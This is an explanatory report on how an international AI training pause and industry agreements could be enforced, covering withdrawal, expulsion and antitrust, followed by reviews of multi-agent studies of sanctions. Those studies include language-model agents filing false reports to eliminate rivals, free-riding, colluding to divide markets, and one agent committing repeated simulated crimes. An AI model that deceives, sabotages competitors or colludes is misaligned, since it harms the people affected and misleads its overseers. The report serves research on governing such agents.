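Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose "relaxation conditions" that must be met before members raise the limit on training. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to end may spend the final months preparing to race, much as students in the expulsion experiments stopped contributing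 in the last period.

Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up with the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members unable to respond in time. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to leave.

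Scher and colleagues try to make leaving unattractive, while Finke worries that members who can't leave will cheat. Aarne and Petrie's model gives Finke's concern some support. In the model, if a country announces its departure and its rival starts preparing the same day, neither has a head start and racing is worth only about 0.68 to each, so leaving openly is less tempting than a secret violation. But four months' notice may be too short if a country can prepare secretly beforehand, and Finke's proposal would let it keep its chips when it leaves.

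The agreement also has to specify what happens to the other members when one leaves. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, any member's notice to leave would end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired two years later. By contrast, the Paris Agreement on climate change continued after the United States withdrew. A country that builds battleships threatens its rivals more directly than one that burns coal, and AI development may pose a similarly direct threat.

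### Companies that would pause if others did

AI companies have discussed pausing in similarly conditional terms. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause. It expected to slow down or stop if its rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same and it could verify this, according to a passage quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Earlier that year it had dropped its promise to pause even if others did not.

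In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement did not call for a pause. A company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

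A company that commits to pause training only if its rivals also pause doesn't break its commitment by training while its rivals are still training. This condition protects careful companies from having to stop alone, but it could also let one violation release all the other companies. Suppose six developers each have a 90 percent chance, independently, of keeping a one-year pause. If the pause requires all six, it has a 53 percent chance of lasting the year. If it can continue with five, the chance rises to 89 percent.

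Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" could allow a pause to continue after a violation by a distant competitor, since such a violation need not release everyone else. But if the other developers would tolerate one violator, every developer would want to be the one that violates. To keep pausing without rewarding the violator, the others would need a penalty that fell only on it.

Companies can also take smaller steps without waiting for their rivals. In November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a substantial delay in such a close race. The delay shows that a company will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety, but not that it would stay paused while a rival overtook it.

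### Can rivals lawfully agree to pause?

In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on slowing development. Competition law may prevent this. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including many agreements to limit output. A court might automatically condemn a pause too, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

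*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the legal risk of each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Truly voluntary pausing carries little risk because the developers haven't agreed to anything, while a contract between them carries considerable risk. A shared auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A pause required by law would not violate the Act.

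Promises, checks and penalties would make a pause more credible, but they also make it legally riskier because they are evidence of an agreement between rivals. Felstead adds that safety may not be an adequate defence, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding. A court might treat catastrophic risks differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

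Expelling a rival raises a separate legal question, which the Supreme Court considered in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without giving a reason or a hearing. The cooperative later said the shop had failed to report a change of ownership, but the shop suspected that the other members objected to its wholesale business. The shop could still buy from the cooperative, but it lost its share of the profits.

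The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically. It recognised that cooperatives need to enforce reasonable rules and held that the lack of a hearing did not decide the matter. Automatic condemnation might be appropriate if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Otherwise, a court should weigh the expulsion's actual effects.

An association of AI companies would face the least legal risk in expelling a developer that had little need of its membership. If the association controlled access to chips or cloud computing, expulsion might restrain the developer, but it would also be much more likely to break the law. The decision also would not protect a pause that was itself illegal. Alaga and Schuett advise developers not to retaliate against companies that stay out.

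Governments could reduce these risks with clearer guidance or, better, a law requiring developers to pause under stated conditions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's November essay includes a speed limit among its principles for legislation. Felstead warns against a general exemption, since companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

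### Expelling the developer that most needs restraint

Members would have the strongest reason to expel a developer that was training a dangerous model and refused to stop. But expulsion would let it continue training without inspections, and the longer it stayed ahead, the less reason it would have to return.

Expulsion could still protect the remaining members, for example by cutting off security research to a developer that had used it to attack them. But they could withhold that research without expelling the developer and still require inspections, much as the African Union takes away a suspended state's vote while still holding the state to its obligations.

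To restrain the developer itself, the response to a violation would have to limit something the developer needs for training. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, members may keep using large chip clusters with supervision, while countries outside face export controls. A country that lost its membership would therefore find it harder to get new chips. It would still have the chips it already owned, so the draft requires countries that leave to give them up.

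National governments can act more directly against companies in their own territory. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model. Neither company had to belong to an agreement for the government to do this. But the US government can't order a developer in China to suspend or delay a model, so an international agreement would still need China's cooperation.

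## Do expulsion and graded penalties work among AI agents?

Researchers can test different penalties on AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take actions towards a goal. They can give a group of agents one set of rules, see which agents break them, and start again with different rules. Nobody can rerun a treaty or an industry code in this way to see whether a different penalty would have worked better.

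### Reporting a rival

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three kinds of competition. Marketing agents wrote posts to win votes from simulated users, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred, and fishing agents shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. Each agent received written rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report one another for breaches, and the only penalty was removal, which meant earning nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

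The groups had between 4 and 64 agents, nearly all running on the Qwen3-Next model, and half of each group were bad actors. The researchers made some of the bad actors by training the model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. They made others with instructions that ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit order to use reports as a weapon.

Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target at once. The badly trained agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot games, although nobody had told them to, and some wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors. Compliant agents were expelled almost as fast as offenders. In the lake game, the same agents mostly reported real breaches, probably because only overfishing neighbours harmed them. Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports even there, and the group lost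 most of its members within three rounds.

Removal makes a false report unusually valuable to the accuser. If ten marketing agents share 100 votes a round equally, removing one raises each of the others from 10 votes to about 11 in every remaining round. A false report that gets an agent removed in the first of 15 rounds would therefore gain the accuser about 16 votes, compared with about 1 if the penalty were a one-round suspension.

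When a single report is enough to expel an agent, even rare false reports add up. An agent with 15 rivals, each with a 1 percent chance per round of falsely reporting it, would have about a 90 percent chance of being expelled within 15 rounds if all the rivals stayed.

### Making false reports less useful

Ye and Steinhardt tested four stricter rules. In all of them, a small language model checked reports before the group removed anyone. One rule also removed any agent whose report failed the check. Two others gave less weight to reports from agents with a poor reputation for accurate reporting.

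Under the simpler reputation rule, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), which starts at 0.67. An agent that files one accurate report for every two false ones can keep its reputation above a third indefinitely. The stricter version makes each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine, reputation falls to 0.33, then 0.17, then 0.10. A newcomer can trigger a check with a single report, but loses that ability after one false report.

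The table shows how much better than chance each rule was at removing offenders instead of compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Rule | Marketing, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Lake, bad training | Marketing, told to lie | Chatbots, told to lie | Lake, told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
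| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Check, with reputations | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Check, with reputations and rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false accusers worked best when bad agents were instructed to lie, but did worse than chance among the badly trained chatbots. Honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports and the checker makes errors, so this rule also removed well-meaning agents. Reputations with rising penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations tested. Under that rule, a mistaken report reduced an agent's influence without eliminating it.

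This is good evidence for graded sanctions against false accusers. It provides little evidence about graded sanctions for breaking the main rules, because one upheld report removed the offender under every rule tested. The scoring also counts removal as correct for any agent that commits even one breach in 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt did not test a warning or a short suspension for a first breach.

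### Do penalties change what agents do?

A fine works only if the agent changes its behaviour in response, and some agents don't. Removal stops those agents too.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four agents play a ten-round public goods game, using six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The option to punish lowered the agents' final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas in experiments with people it raises them by about 12.

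At three of the six sizes, agents tended to punish the most generous contributors, which gave nobody a reason to contribute more. People also had more room to improve, since without punishment they ended at about 3 tokens and the agents at 8 to 16. Still, with punishment, people reached about 15, while the best model in the main comparison reached about 14. These are small, older models, so stronger ones may respond differently.

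In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. o1-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), chose the group with sanctions only 28 percent of the time and contributed a quarter or less of its tokens 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are not reasoning models, chose the group with sanctions at least 97 percent of the time and never contributed so little. However, at its medium setting, the reasoning model o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode.

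Punishment probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Llama cooperated, because both rewarded others far more often than they punished them. They may just have been more cooperative models. A regime can't count on finding such models now, because *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always cheat in one-off games, whether or not they are reasoning models.

### A town with one persistent offender

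In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for two or three days of game time. All ten ran on the same Grok model, but each had its own character description. They could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings.

In one set of runs, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and the town penalised the offender if the report was proved. When proof depended on witnesses, 42 percent of reports succeeded, and there were 154 crimes over five runs. When the town kept a signed record of every action, 92 percent succeeded, and there were 118 crimes over five runs.

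The penalties did not stop the main offender, an agent named Anchor, which committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

Anchor was instructed in its description to "manufacture productive conflict", so being reported may have given it more of the conflict it was supposed to produce. The penalties were also too weak to deter someone who weighed gains against losses. An agent gained 80 points by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proved, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report were proved, the expected loss would have been about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. The penalty would have had to be above roughly 240 points to outweigh the gain.

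The other nine agents committed 28 crimes under witness evidence and 11 under the signed record. More certain penalties may have deterred some of them, although their instructions also stated that proof was certain. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another study, *Law in Silico*, in which harsher punishments lowered simulated crime rates.

The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the town's records dishonestly. It let 71 of Anchor's crimes through, upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents made, and upheld all 55 false reports that the researchers had scripted against the other two organisations. Agents could have proposed removing the dishonest organisation's members, but none did. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, all 55 false reports failed.

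Those 55 reports amount to 11 per run, against only six agents. If one finding had meant expulsion, the dishonest organisation could have removed all its rivals in every run. An owner on the lake who employed the warden would have the same power.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the shared-record system that did so well in their own study, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run. They also used only one model, and a single agent committed most of the crimes.

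### Blocking a breach, or agreeing on a price

In a simulated town, software can also block an action before it happens. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues set it to block all four crimes, it stopped 124 attempts in eight runs and no crime occurred. A regime that can block a breach has less need to decide what to do about the offender. But software can only block what it can detect, and it can't reliably detect whether a permitted message is misleading.

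Tewolde and colleagues compared other ways to sustain cooperation by having six models play four games like the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved on average.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% |
| Contracts, in which agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |
| A mediator, which plays for those who delegate to it and follows a plan everyone knows | 70% |
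| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past conduct | 23–32% |

Threats like grim trigger can in theory sustain full cooperation under all of these arrangements, but the agents used records badly. They nearly always cheated a partner that had cheated in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. A good reputation therefore brought little reward. Records that also covered the partners' own past partners did worse than simpler ones.

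A contract resembles a fine that members agree on in advance, and its success suggests that agents respond better to a stated penalty than to a threat of shunning. However, the software collected every payment, which a real regime might struggle to do. Repeated play did much better once the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, reaching 99 percent of the possible gain without any contract or mediator.

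*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a public rulebook with automatic sanctions and ways for an offender to regain good standing. Pairs of agents ran rival firms, and the breach was colluding to divide the market. A written ban alone had no reliable effect. Under the rulebook, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. This shows that a regime can control agents without expelling them. It does not show that the sanctions worked better than expulsion would have, and in this market expelling one of the two firms would have left a monopoly.

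### Ladders that remain proposals

Some researchers have proposed full sets of graded penalties for agents. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes one for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. It starts with a warning, then limits how often the agent can act, then suspends its privileges and finally bans it. An agent that seems broken is quarantined for a limited time, which counts against it only if nobody repairs it. Johnson simulated the wider system with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions, so they remain untested.

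Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose three levels of exclusion. An offender would first lose access to valuable dealings, then be suspended for a fixed time, and be banned permanently only for repeated or severe breaches. A regime could also remove specific abilities, such as private messaging or the use of certain tools. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which larger penalties nearly eliminated collusion, but the participants were simple pricing programs that learned directly from each penalty.

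Agents built on language models may not learn in this way. Johnson points out that an agent without lasting memory may not know that it was penalized in the previous round. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) adds that a sanction works only if the agent acts as though it has a stake that others can affect. An operator can put the agent's record into its instructions, but the agent may ignore it. In that case, a suspension would protect the other members while it lasted but would not help prevent another breach afterward.

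### Who or what is the member?

On the lake, an expelled owner can't come back as somebody else. An AI agent consists of a model and a set of instructions, and it has an operator, the person or company that runs it. The regime has to decide which of these it has admitted and which it would expel.

If the member is the running agent, its operator can start another copy with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could also release a slightly altered model under a new name. Johnson's protocol makes this less useful by giving newcomers little influence until they build a record.

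Expelling the model would remove every copy, which makes sense if the fault lies in the model, as it did in Ye and Steinhardt's badly trained agents. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, it would have removed not only Anchor but also nine agents that rarely committed crimes, even though rewriting Anchor's description might have been enough.

Copies also make breaches hard to count. Suppose a faulty update leads 500 copies of an agent to break the same rule one morning. Under graded penalties, treating the copies as separate members would result in 500 first warnings and no restrictions. Counting all 500 breaches against their operator might get it expelled for a single mistake. It would be better to suspend all the copies until the operator fixes the fault and then record one breach.

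An operator can remember a penalty, pay a fine and repair its agents, so it is usually the best target for deterrence. The other members first need to know who the operator is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would tie each agent to an identified legal person. The paper's definition of an agent includes copies that agents make of themselves.

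Expelling operators for a single agent's breach would hurt large operators most. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a breach in any month, the company has about a 63 percent chance of at least one breach in the first month. The regime could instead stop the offending agent immediately, give the company a deadline to repair it, and increase penalties if the company misses the deadline or deploys an agent with the same fault again.
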